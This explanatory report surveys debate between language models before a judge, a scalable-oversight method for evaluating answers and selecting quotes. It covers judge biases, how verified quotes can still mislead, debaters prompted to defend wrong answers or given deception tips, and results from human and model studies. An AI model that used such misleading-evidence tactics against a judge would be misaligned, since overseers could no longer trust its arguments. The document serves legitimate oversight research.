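# Debate between language models before a judge, for selecting quotes and evaluating answers

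## How a debate before a judge works

Debate before a judge is a way to evaluate answers using language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Two models, the debaters, argue for competing answers. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the arguments and decides between them. Researchers want to use debate to improve grading, since models already stand in for human raters in much routine work, and to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) expect models to surpass the experts who label their answers today, and ask whether a weaker judge can still tell when a stronger model is right.

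A related method is also called debate. Several model judges grade the same answer, read one another's verdicts and revise their own, and a program combines the results. No model argues for an assigned side, and there is no separate judge. In this report, "panel debate" means this discussion among judges, and "judged debate" means the method with debaters and a separate judge.

### Why one model judge is not enough

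Models now do much of the grading because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that the same job with three human raters per answer would cost $5,000 to $7,500. Leaderboards and the training of new models rely on such scores, so a judge's faults can affect both.

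The best-known fault of language model judges is sensitivity to the order of the answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how often seven models changed their verdicts when two answers were swapped, after subtracting the changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37% of its verdicts and GPT-4o, from 2024, changed 21%, while five judges from 2026 changed between 1% and 6%. The fault has therefore largely gone from current models, though raw counts can hide this because they include changes that also occur on repetition. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report that MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar raw rate of 15% for Qwen3.8-27B, but about nine of those fifteen percentage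 points also appeared when the same prompt was repeated.

Length still affects verdicts, though some models favour longer answers and others shorter ones. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, paired answers with longer versions that added only filler. On a scale from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer), Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. The 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues lean towards shorter answers. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19% of their verdicts, mostly against that answer. Some of those changes may be sound, because both answers were correct and differed mainly in clarity, which padding reduces. Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's five judges. One scored +0.76 in favour of headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose.

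A judge may also favour its own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues took pairs of answers that two other models had scored as practically equal, and had 20 models choose between their own answer and another model's. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own in 74% of pairs regardless of the order in which the two were shown. When neither answer was its own, it settled on a pre-selected one in 43% of pairs. The difference, 0.31, measures self-preference and was the largest of any model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.23, which means it favoured other models' answers. Eight models leaned significantly towards their own answers and nine leaned away from them. The subtraction removes the effect of a model's general decisiveness but may not remove the effect of style, because a model that both writes and favours short answers would still appear to prefer its own.

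Results also depend on which model judges. Yang, Hou and Yang found no judge that was best on all four test sets. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the 32-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, but accuracy went from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, a broader set. The same judge's preferences also shift depending on which pair of answers it is shown, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), although an explicit list of criteria reduces this effect considerably.

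Having two models argue first does not remove these problems. A judge that favors long answers may also favor long speeches, so Khan and colleagues cap the length of speeches. They also run each model verdict twice, swapping the order of the debaters. Debate is meant to give the judge more information about where an answer is weak.

A debater wins only if the judge rejects the other side, so it has a reason to expose any false claim its opponent makes. It is easier for the judge to check a flaw that a debater has pointed out than to find it alone.

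This basic hope goes back to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues. Its second half is more likely to fail. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a criticism can itself be hard to assess. A criticism of that criticism may then help, which is why the debate has further rounds.

### Judged debate, step by step

Khan and colleagues ran the procedure as follows.

1. The experimenters take a question about a story, with one correct and one incorrect answer, and assign one answer to each debater. The debaters can read the story. The judge cannot.
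2. Each debater receives a prompt with the rules of the game, its assigned answer and the transcript so far. The prompt asks for an argument, of at most 150 words, that will persuade the judge and show why the opponent's claims are false. The debater may first write private notes that nobody else sees, and it may quote the story; a program marks each quotation that matches the text.
3. Both debaters write at the same time, so neither sees the other's speech for that round. The two speeches then join the transcript. A round is one turn of speech by every participant, and there are three.
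4. The judge receives the question, both answers and the transcript, and must pick the correct answer. That choice is the output.

These experiments measure judge accuracy using debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side has a more skilful debater. In an interactive version, the judge may also question the debaters after each round.

Some judged debates don't assign positions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a proposer-critic debate, in which one model produces its own answer and argues for it, and a second model says whether it agrees and why. The judge sees the whole problem and labels the answer correct or incorrect.

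In an invented example of the assigned version, the judge must decide why Marta, a character in a story, sells her boat. Answer A is that she needed money for her brother's operation, and answer B is that she had lost interest in sailing. The debater for A quotes the line "The clinic wanted the money by Friday." The debater for B quotes "She had not taken the boat out since spring." Both quotations are genuine, and a judge who has not read the story has little basis for choosing between them. In the second round, the debater for A replies that the boat stayed ashore because it was damaged, and quotes "All summer she asked the yard when the hull would be ready." The debater for B finds nothing in the story to rebut this and repeats the line about spring. The judge picks A. B's evidence was accurate but left out why the boat stayed ashore, and only a participant with both the story and a motive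 to look was likely to point that out.

### Panel debate, step by step

Panel procedures vary more. The description below follows *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, and includes differences from *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early system.

1. Every judge receives the same question, the same answer or answers to grade, and the same list of permitted verdicts or scores. In *ChatEval* the prompt also has a slot for a role, which gives each judge a different persona.
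2. Each judge gives a verdict with its reasons, without seeing anyone else's.
3. Each judge then sees its own previous verdict beside those of its peers. The prompt asks it to reflect on them, criticise them and refine its own.
4. Step 3 repeats until the judges agree or reach a limit, which is five rounds in *SLMJury*.
5. A program turns the last verdicts into one. For a choice between options it takes the commonest verdict. For scores, *ChatEval* takes the average.

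In Chan and colleagues' default setting, the judges speak in a set order instead of starting independently, so the second judge's prompt already includes the first judge's opinion.

In another version of the invented example about Marta's boat, three model judges score only answer A, from 1 to 5, for how well the story supports it. All three can read the story. Their first scores are 5, 3 and 2. The third judge's reason for its 2 is that nothing links the boat to the clinic. It raises its score to 4 after reading the first judge's reasons, which cite the Friday deadline. The first judge lowers its score to 4 because the story never states the motive outright, and the second stays at 3. The average rises from 3.3 to 3.7.

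Here the revision looks like an improvement. But the third judge could have been right, and nothing in the procedure required anyone to keep defending the low score, whereas a debater assigned that position would have had to. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports this loss of dissent in panels of model judges. After debate, wrong decisions no longer have the minority votes that might have revealed the error, so a panel's unanimity is weak evidence that its verdict is correct.

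### What to compare a debate with

A debate can seem effective simply because it gives the judge more to read or uses more computation. Three comparison conditions help separate these explanations.

In direct judging, the judge decides without seeing any arguments. Comparing debate with direct judging shows the total effect of the arguments, whatever the cause. How hard it is for debate to do better depends on what the judge can already see. In Marta's case, the judge would have only a question and two answers, so almost any honest quotation would help. It is much harder to improve on a judge who already has the whole problem and the proposed answer, which is also the condition closest to how people use model graders in practice.

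In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge decides. A consultant for answer B would have shown the judge the line about spring and never mentioned the hull. Khan and colleagues allow a consultant 300 words per turn and each debater 150, so the judge reads the same amount either way. The remaining difference between debate and consultancy is more or less the effect of having an opponent.

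Studies differ in how they choose which answer the consultant defends. Khan and colleagues make the consultant argue for the correct answer in half the runs and the incorrect one in the other half, so a judge who always accepted its answer would be right 50% of the time. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not give makes consultancy artificially weak, and they let the consultant argue for its own answer instead. One of their debaters, Qwen3.5-122B, solves 73.7% of the programming problems unaided, so a judge who accepted every answer it argued for would be right about that often. Debate can more easily improve on the first kind of consultancy, so interpreting a reported gain requires knowing which kind the study used.

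In a majority vote, several judges decide independently and the most common verdict wins. If a panel debate does no better than a vote among the same judges, the discussion added nothing. Voting takes little compute but may barely improve accuracy. When Yang, Hou and Yang sampled the smallest Qwen3 model one, three and five times on LLMBar, accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 47.5% and 48.2%, because the model nearly always repeated its mistakes.

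All of these comparisons need the same underlying model on both sides. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, compared a three-member panel with a single judge on six datasets and found differences from +8.5 to −4.4 percentage points. But the panel and the single judge ran on different model variants, so the results do not isolate the effect of debate, as Ji acknowledges.

### Three measures of reliability

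Studies use different measures to call a judge reliable. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a known answer. When there is no known answer, such as when judging which of two essays is better, studies can measure agreement with human raters. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge gets the same item again.

Raw agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect from two raters who hand out their verdicts at random in their usual proportions, then

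κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose a model judge and a human rater each mark the same 100 answers as good or bad (the numbers are invented):

| | Human: good | Human: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 65 | 15 |
| Judge: bad | 5 | 15 |

The judge and the human agree on 80 of 100 answers. The judge marks 80% as good and the human 70%, so by chance both would mark 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of answers as good and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% as bad, for a total chance agreement of 62%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. A judge that marked every answer as good would agree with the human 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

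*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, trusting a judge with a kappa above 0.6 and raw agreement above 80%. Any fixed threshold is awkward because people do not always meet it. Yang, Hou and Yang report a kappa among human annotators of 0.92 on PandaLM but only 0.56 on a set of technical questions. The best model judges reached 0.75 on PandaLM and 0.62 on the technical questions, so they exceeded the kappa threshold even where the human annotators did not.

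Accuracy has the same weakness as raw agreement, and Elasky and colleagues avoid it by using a score called macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 combines the fraction of answers given that verdict that deserved it with the fraction of answers deserving it that received it. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that calls everything correct has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41, because its F1 is 0.82 for the verdict "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

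A common remedy for order effects is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. The final verdict then no longer depends on which answer comes first, but accuracy can fall. When Soumik tested this with GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with human raters on MT-Bench, a set of everyday comparisons, rose from 65.0% to 66.5%, which is within the noise. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3% because ties replaced correct verdicts.

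Consistency is the easiest of the three to get without the others. Kev 4B is a small model that returns a probability for each option and writes no explanation. When Lukassen and colleagues sent it the same pairs of everyday answers again, it repeated all its verdicts, but it chose the answer that the dataset marks as better in 65% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated 96.4% of its verdicts and chose the better answer in 80% of cases.

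## How debaters choose quotes and how the quotes are checked

When a judge cannot read the source, a debate depends on which parts the debaters show and whether the judge can trust that those parts are genuine. Two early experiments studied the choice of evidence almost on its own by letting participants show pieces of the source but not argue about them.

### The pixel game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) used images of handwritten digits in place of text and a small image classifier as the judge. Only the debaters see the full image. One names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing one pixel at a time, until the judge has four or six pixels. Neither debater can fake a pixel, though the liar can choose pixels that mislead. The judge scores the two named digits, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

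The judge had learned to recognise digits from random pixels. On its own, it named the right digit out of ten 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so they played close to optimally. The honest debater won on 85.2% of images with four pixels and 88.9% with six. The rules favoured the dishonest debater, because Irving and colleagues tried all nine false digits on each image and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of them convinced the judge.

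Part of this gain comes from the judge having to compare only two digits instead of ten. In a second version, the liar names no digit in advance and wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. The honest debater then wins on 59.7% of images with four pixels and 74.4% with six. These rates are still about 12 and 15 percentage points above the judge's accuracy with random pixels, even though the liar chose half the pixels. Naming a digit in advance hurts the liar because it can't later switch to a digit that better fits the pixels already shown. Text debates keep this rule when they assign each debater an answer at the start.

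The lies that worked were mostly of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect these lies worked because debaters are allowed to reveal only pixels that are part of the digit. An honest debater therefore can't disprove an 8 by showing a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. Quotes are limited in a similar way, because they can rarely show that a story leaves something out.

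Irving and colleagues also explain why the evidence must be genuine. Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. But the judge does not have to see all the evidence. In another game, human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog. Each can say anything to a human judge but may reveal only one pixel. If one debater lies about the colour of a spot, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so a debater who lets a claim stand in effect accepts it. The possibility of a check can therefore keep debaters honest about many claims that nobody checks. Irving and colleagues tried this game only informally, and found lying extremely difficult when the debaters knew how to play.

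### Sentences chosen to persuade

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, applied a similar idea to reading comprehension. They assigned an agent to each possible answer to an exam question. Each agent argued only by quoting sentences from the passage, which it chose to make a judge model as confident as possible in that agent's answer. The strongest judges were versions of BERT, an early language model, that the researchers had trained on exam questions.

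One type of agent chooses by searching. Let *p*(*i* | *E*) be the probability that the judge gives to answer *i* after reading the question, the options and only the sentences in *E*. An agent that has already chosen the sentences in *E* next adds

*s*\* = argmax*ₛ* *p*(*i* | *E* ∪ {*s*}),

which means that it tries every sentence *s* in the passage and keeps the one that leaves the judge most confident in answer *i*. Another type of agent learns to predict the judge's reaction instead of testing each sentence. Neither type needs to know which answer is right.

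Perez and colleagues then showed people only one sentence from the passage and asked them to answer the question. The table gives results for 100 questions from RACE, a set of English exams with four options per question.

| Sentence shown | Readers choosing the supported answer when it was right | Readers choosing the supported answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Chosen by people | 75.1% | 30.4% |
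| Chosen by the best agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |

The best agent chose sentences about as well as people did, and all of its sentences came directly from the passage. They were more persuasive when they supported right answers, but they also roughly doubled how often readers chose a wrong answer.

In one example from DREAM, a set of exams about dialogues, two people discuss what will change in the next fifty years, and the question is what they are talking about. The options are computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future. For each option, an agent found a sentence that made the judge more than 99% confident in that option.

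Some passages offer fewer quotes that could support a wrong answer. Perez and colleagues also tried SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short extracts from a passage, and agents learned to convince the judge only when arguing for the right answer. If a question asks for a date and the passage mentions only one, for example, it is hard to find a quote that supports a different answer.

The agents could also compete, in which case readers saw the sentences that the agents chose for all the answers, about a fifth of the passage. With the most helpful agents, readers answered 73.2% of RACE questions correctly, compared with 52.5% when they saw no sentences and 82.3% when they saw the whole passage. On DREAM, the figures were 83.8%, 43.3% and 93.0%.

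Competition between agents accounts for only part of the readers' accuracy. A simple program picked the sentences most similar to the question, without looking at the answers, and readers who saw those sentences answered 69.7% of questions correctly on RACE and 79.1% on DREAM. The best competing agents beat the program by 3.5 percentage points on RACE and 4.7 on DREAM, with 100 questions per set, but different agents did best on each set. Some competing agents did worse than the program.

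A more persuasive agent was not always more helpful either. On DREAM, an agent that searched with the larger BERT model convinced readers slightly more often overall than one using the smaller model. But when agents using the same model competed, readers scored 75.0% with the larger model and 83.8% with the smaller. Perez and colleagues explain that the larger model was better at finding support for wrong answers and worse at finding it for right ones. BERT was weak at reading comprehension by current standards, scoring at most 69.4% on RACE with the full passage, so these figures may not hold for newer models.

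### How a debate prompt handles quotes

Khan and colleagues let debaters argue as well as quote. Their prompt gives the rules and the assigned answer, followed by a message that confirms the answer and is written as if the debater had already replied. This made debaters less likely to concede, which models often do when they have to defend a wrong answer.

Both debaters get the same prompt except for the answer they are assigned to defend. Khan and colleagues also tried adding tips on how to deceive to the prompt of the debater defending the wrong answer. Judge accuracy went up, but usually because that debater wrote that it was defending the wrong answer.

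The advice for the debater's private notes changes each round. In the first round, the debater plans an opening statement with enough background for someone who has not read the story. In the second, it looks for flaws in the opponent's argument, and in the third, it answers the opponent's criticism. Without this advice, debaters often repeated themselves or added to their own case instead of attacking the other side. The prompt also tells them to list possible quotes in their notes, which led them to quote more.

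Speeches can have at most 150 words. The prompt asks for about 100, and a program rejects any speech that is over the limit or under 70 words. Khan and colleagues generate three candidates for each speech they need, to raise the chance that enough will fit. If too few do, the program shortens one that is too long. If the cut falls inside a quote, the program closes the quote so that it can still check the remaining part.

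Debaters must put each quote between tags, markers that a program can recognise. They are told in the prompt that repeating a quote has no advantage, that they should always introduce more, and that they should point out when the opponent has given no quotes.

After each speech, the program removes punctuation and capital letters from both the quotes and the story. It then searches the story for each quote and marks the quote as verified if it finds exactly the same words in the same order, and as unverified otherwise. It does not check quotes without tags, and the judge should treat these as unverified too.

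The judge's prompt explains the marks and says to trust only verified quotes. Early versions of this prompt did not work. Khan and colleagues changed the marks in debates on 150 questions, for example by marking one side's verified quotes as unverified. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they changed. They then explained the marks more explicitly and added advice on how the judge should reason. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side had unverified quotes and low when the right side had them, though the judges still sometimes believed unverified quotes. These judges were models from 2023, and a newer one may need less explanation.

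Verified quotes made a large difference when Khan and colleagues compared debates with only arguments, only quotes, and both. The judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it saw only quotes, so adding arguments to the quotes helped the wrong side more than the right side. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because they are easier for people to follow and closer to how people use language models.

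Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, adapted these prompts for three sets of questions about articles. They replaced "quotes" and "stories" with "passages" and "articles", and numbered the answers instead of lettering them. They kept the check for exact matches. Their prompt states that debaters will earn points for showing that an opponent's passage is misleading and for giving background about the article.

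Kenton and colleagues also ran debates on questions that had no article. For these, they removed the rules about passages and told debaters to make clear claims instead. The judge had no verified quotes and had to assess the claims itself.

### What a string match establishes

The program checks a quote with a string match, which compares the characters in the quote with those in the story. A match shows that the quoted words appear together in the story, which rules out invented quotes and quotes that join two distant phrases.

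A match does not show that the quote is relevant, that it means the same thing in context, or that the debater has presented all the important evidence. The quote may also be false, since a character in a story may be lying or mistaken.

The method that Khan and colleagues describe would also accept some misleading quotes. Because the program ignores punctuation, a debater could quote the question "He stole the ring?" as the statement "He stole the ring". A debater could also start a quote just after the words "It is not true that" and still get a match.

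In an invented story, someone burns down a mill, and the judge must decide who did it. Answer A is Ines, the baker, and answer B is the miller. The debater for A quotes Ines: "I lit the fire, and I would light it again." The program marks the quote as verified. It looks like a conclusive confession to a judge who has not read the story.

The debater for B then quotes the sentence just before it: "She had practised the words all night, so that they would stop asking about her son." The program verifies this quote too. The judge can now see that Ines may have confessed to protect her son, so her confession, though quoted accurately, is no longer good evidence that she lit the fire. The debater for B still needs evidence against the miller, because a false confession by Ines does not show that he is guilty.

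In this case, one sentence was enough to restore the context. The debater for B would have a harder task if the only reason to doubt Ines was that no scene placed her near the mill that night. The debater could say so but could not prove it with a quote, just as the honest player in the pixel game could not reveal a blank pixel. The debater could still challenge the opponent to quote a scene that places Ines at the mill. If the opponent had none, the judge would have a reason to doubt the confession.

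An opponent can only correct a misleading quote if it finds the right passage. Khan and colleagues found that human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 67% of those debates, one cause was that the debater for the right answer had chosen its quotes poorly. Often the story contained a line that clearly proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim, but the debater did not use it. Another common fault was repeating old quotes instead of finding new ones.

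Better debaters would not prevent every wrong decision. In 26% of the wrong decisions, the right answer was hard to show with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Some decisions had more than one cause. Khan and colleagues attributed none of the errors in debates to unverified quotes from the debater arguing for the right answer. With GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, finding the best quotes was a bigger problem than quoting them accurately.

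The problem was worse in consultancy, where judges chose the wrong answer 22% of the time. In 74% of those cases, they had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. The judges could ask questions, but when no contrary evidence appeared, they could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

### Choosing between two quotes for the same claim

These experiments cover two tasks. In a debate, the quotes support rival answers, and each debater explains why its quotes matter. In the work by Perez and colleagues, the sentences have to persuade the reader by themselves. A third task is to decide which of two quotes better supports the same claim, as an editor might when choosing a quote for an article.

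Success at the first two tasks does not guarantee success at the third. When quotes support different answers, researchers can check whether the judge picked the right answer. But knowing that a claim is true does not show which of two quotes supporting it is better, so researchers need another standard, such as the opinion of people who have read the whole source.

Parts of the existing experiments resemble this task. A search agent chooses a sentence by comparing how well each sentence in the passage supports the same answer. Khan and colleagues generate up to 32 speeches for the same answer, often with different quotes, and a second model selects the one most likely to persuade the judge. This selection made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy.

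Both methods look for the most persuasive evidence, which may not be the best evidence. In the invented story, Ines's confession is probably the most persuasive quote for the claim that she lit the fire, but an editor who had read the whole story would reject it.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) describes a more direct comparison, though without a debate. A model answers a controversial yes-or-no question after receiving two paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". It does this for every such pair of paragraphs, in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which the model's answer agrees with it.

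The paragraphs support opposite answers, so this is still not a comparison of two quotes for the same claim. A paragraph might win because it contains good evidence or because the model was already more likely to choose its answer. In a debate about two quotes for one claim, each debater could defend one quote and argue that the other was less relevant or taken out of context. The judge would need to see the text around both quotes to check these arguments. None of the experiments described here tested such a debate.

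### When models have to find the evidence first

So far, the debaters have worked from a single source that they could read in full. In many practical tasks, models first have to search for documents. Two models may then find different evidence, or draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

In *Reasoning Court*, Wu and Cardie (2025) tested a system with two agents and a judge. For most questions, each agent searches Wikipedia, reads what it finds and decides what to look up next, for up to seven steps. The judge then receives both answers, along with the agents' reasoning and all the text they retrieved. It chooses the better-supported answer, or writes its own if neither is good enough.

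The agents work separately and never respond to each other, so this is not a debate. Wu and Cardie left out the arguments to reduce costs and to avoid the risk of a persuasive but misleading argument swaying the judge. The system doesn't need a string match to check quotes, because the judge receives the retrieved text itself rather than quotes copied by the agents.

In one example, the question is whether two people were both television writers. One agent answers yes because it assumes that a man who produced television programmes also wrote them. The other answers no because the text describes only one of the two as a television writer. The judge identifies the first agent's mistake and chooses the second agent's answer.

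Wu and Cardie tested the system on three sets of questions. In HotpotQA, models must combine facts from Wikipedia, and in FEVER they check factual claims. In MuSiQue, they must combine information spread among 20 paragraphs, some of which are irrelevant. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave exactly the expected answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
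| One agent that searches | 36.2% | 64.8% | 30.4% |
| Debate without searching | 34.0% | 59.4% | 7.6% |
| Two agents that search, and a judge | 42.2% | 74.0% | 36.0% |

With the judge, the system was more accurate than a single agent on all three datasets. It also did better than a majority vote among three agents that searched, by 3.6 percentage points on HotpotQA, 8.2 on FEVER and 5.4 on MuSiQue, so comparing the evidence behind the answers was more useful than counting how many agents gave each one.

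The debaters in that comparison could not search, so the low scores for debate mostly show how much the models needed the documents. The experiment cannot show whether debate would help models that had the same evidence.

The judge was useful mainly when the agents disagreed. When one agent was right and the other wrong, the judge chose the right answer in 80 of 95 cases on FEVER and 48 of 53 on HotpotQA. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, it corrected them in only 1 of 88 cases on FEVER and in none of 115 on HotpotQA.

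Shared errors were a serious problem. On HotpotQA, they were more than twice as common as cases in which only one agent was right. A debate with assigned positions might help, because one debater would have to argue against the shared answer. But that debater would have to be defending the correct answer and be able to find evidence for it, and Wu and Cardie did not test this.

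## Judges who see only the quotes

In most experiments on judged debate, the judge cannot read the source and sees only what the debaters quote from it. The best-known evidence for debate comes from this hidden-text setting. It followed two experiments in which judges could read the story and debate did not help.

### QuALITY and the hidden story

Nearly all of these experiments use questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about texts of up to 6,000 words. Pang and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they paid 22 writers, most with degrees or experience in literature or teaching, to read whole texts and write questions about them.

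Three or five people then answered each question with no time limit. Another five had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Most of the people with a time limit got 3,360 of the 6,737 questions wrong, and these count as hard. In a later check, the majority vote of readers without a time limit was correct on 89.1% of a sample of hard questions. The best model of 2021 answered 46.7% of the hard questions correctly.

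The debate experiments keep only two of the four answer options, the correct one and a wrong one that had tempted readers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

Hiding the story from the judge imitates a gap in expertise. Experimenters need to know the correct answers to score the judge, and the debaters can find those answers in the story, but the judge cannot look them up. Fiction works well because general knowledge rarely helps. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges stated how likely each answer was before the debate began. In 91% of debates, they gave both answers a probability between 45% and 55%.

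Showing the judge only quotes imitates just one kind of gap, in which the debaters have read more than the judge but do not necessarily reason better. One line from the story can sometimes settle a question, but much expert knowledge is harder to pass on. For example, Michael and colleagues note that an expert's trained intuition may rest on many cases and have no short justification.

### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

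For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to play the debaters. Each read a story and wrote a single argument for one of two answers, in at most 500 characters and with one to three quotes. Writers did not reply to the other side. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if the answer was wrong.

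The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the whole story. For each question, some judges had only the story, some also had the quotes, and some had the story, quotes and arguments. The quotes helped, but adding the arguments did not help further. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted readers both with and without a time limit. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes, and 71.7% with the quotes and arguments.

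Lack of time does not seem to explain the result. Most judges answered before the 90 seconds were up, and in a pilot, giving them 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference. Mistrust of the arguments may have contributed. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding the arguments misled them.

The lack of replies was another possible explanation, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second turn, in which ten writers rebutted the existing arguments. The judges were the best 16 of 32 people from a pilot. They had five minutes for each decision and could abstain.

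| What the judge saw | Incentive to abstain | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotes | Weak | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotes, arguments and rebuttals | Weak | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotes | Strong | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, quotes, arguments and rebuttals | Strong | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

On the questions that judges answered, the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy. Poor writing is an unlikely cause, because two people rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. They also rated the arguments for right answers higher than those for wrong ones.

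In both experiments, the judges who saw no arguments still saw the quotes that both sides had picked. The comparison therefore measured what arguments add when a judge already has the story and a good selection of quotes, which is a narrower question than the titles suggest.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely. The judge could question the debaters and decided when each debate ended. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were hard and needed more than a sentence or two of context. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotes from the story. A consultant, whose assigned answer was right half the time, could write twice as much.

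After every round, the judge stated a probability for each answer. The judge's final score was

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is certain and right at once scores 0, and one who says 50% scores −1. Giving the right answer only 10% costs much more, with a score of −3.3. This rewards judges for reporting their real confidence. The charge for extra rounds also discourages them from continuing until they have read most of the story through quotes.

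Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Some questions had debatable answers, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge who knew the story would have been right only about 92.5% of the time. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

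The ten-point difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The debates also started in February 2023, but Michael and colleagues didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, and the group of participants changed during those months. They checked their results with partial controls for these differences.

They also replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, and debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. People judging GPT-4 were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 introduced less than half as much new quoted text per round as the human debaters did. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% in debates between people. Judges also rated it worse at answering its opponent.

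### Debates between models

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used a simpler, one-round debate because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one speech without seeing the other's, and a judge based on the same model read both. The judge chose the right answer to 73.1% of 500 questions, compared with 67.2% for a "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers. After Radhakrishnan had trained both the debaters and the judge, the judge scored 77.7% with the speeches and 67.0% without them. The blind judge scored well above the 50% expected by chance, so the wording of the questions and answers must have contained clues to the right answer.

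Khan and colleagues returned to longer debates with three rounds, and used GPT-4-Turbo for the debaters. In the main tests, the debaters wrote 16 versions of each speech and used the most persuasive one. The test with human judges had 47 questions and 21 judges. Khan and colleagues had selected these judges from 30 people by how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without checking how often they were right.

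The table compares results for judges who could not read the story. "No arguments" means the judge saw only the question and the two answers.

| Study | Debaters | Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Radhakrishnan, before training | Claude 2 | Claude 2 | 67% | not tested | 73% |
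| Radhakrishnan, after training | Claude 2 | Claude 2 | 67% | not tested | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

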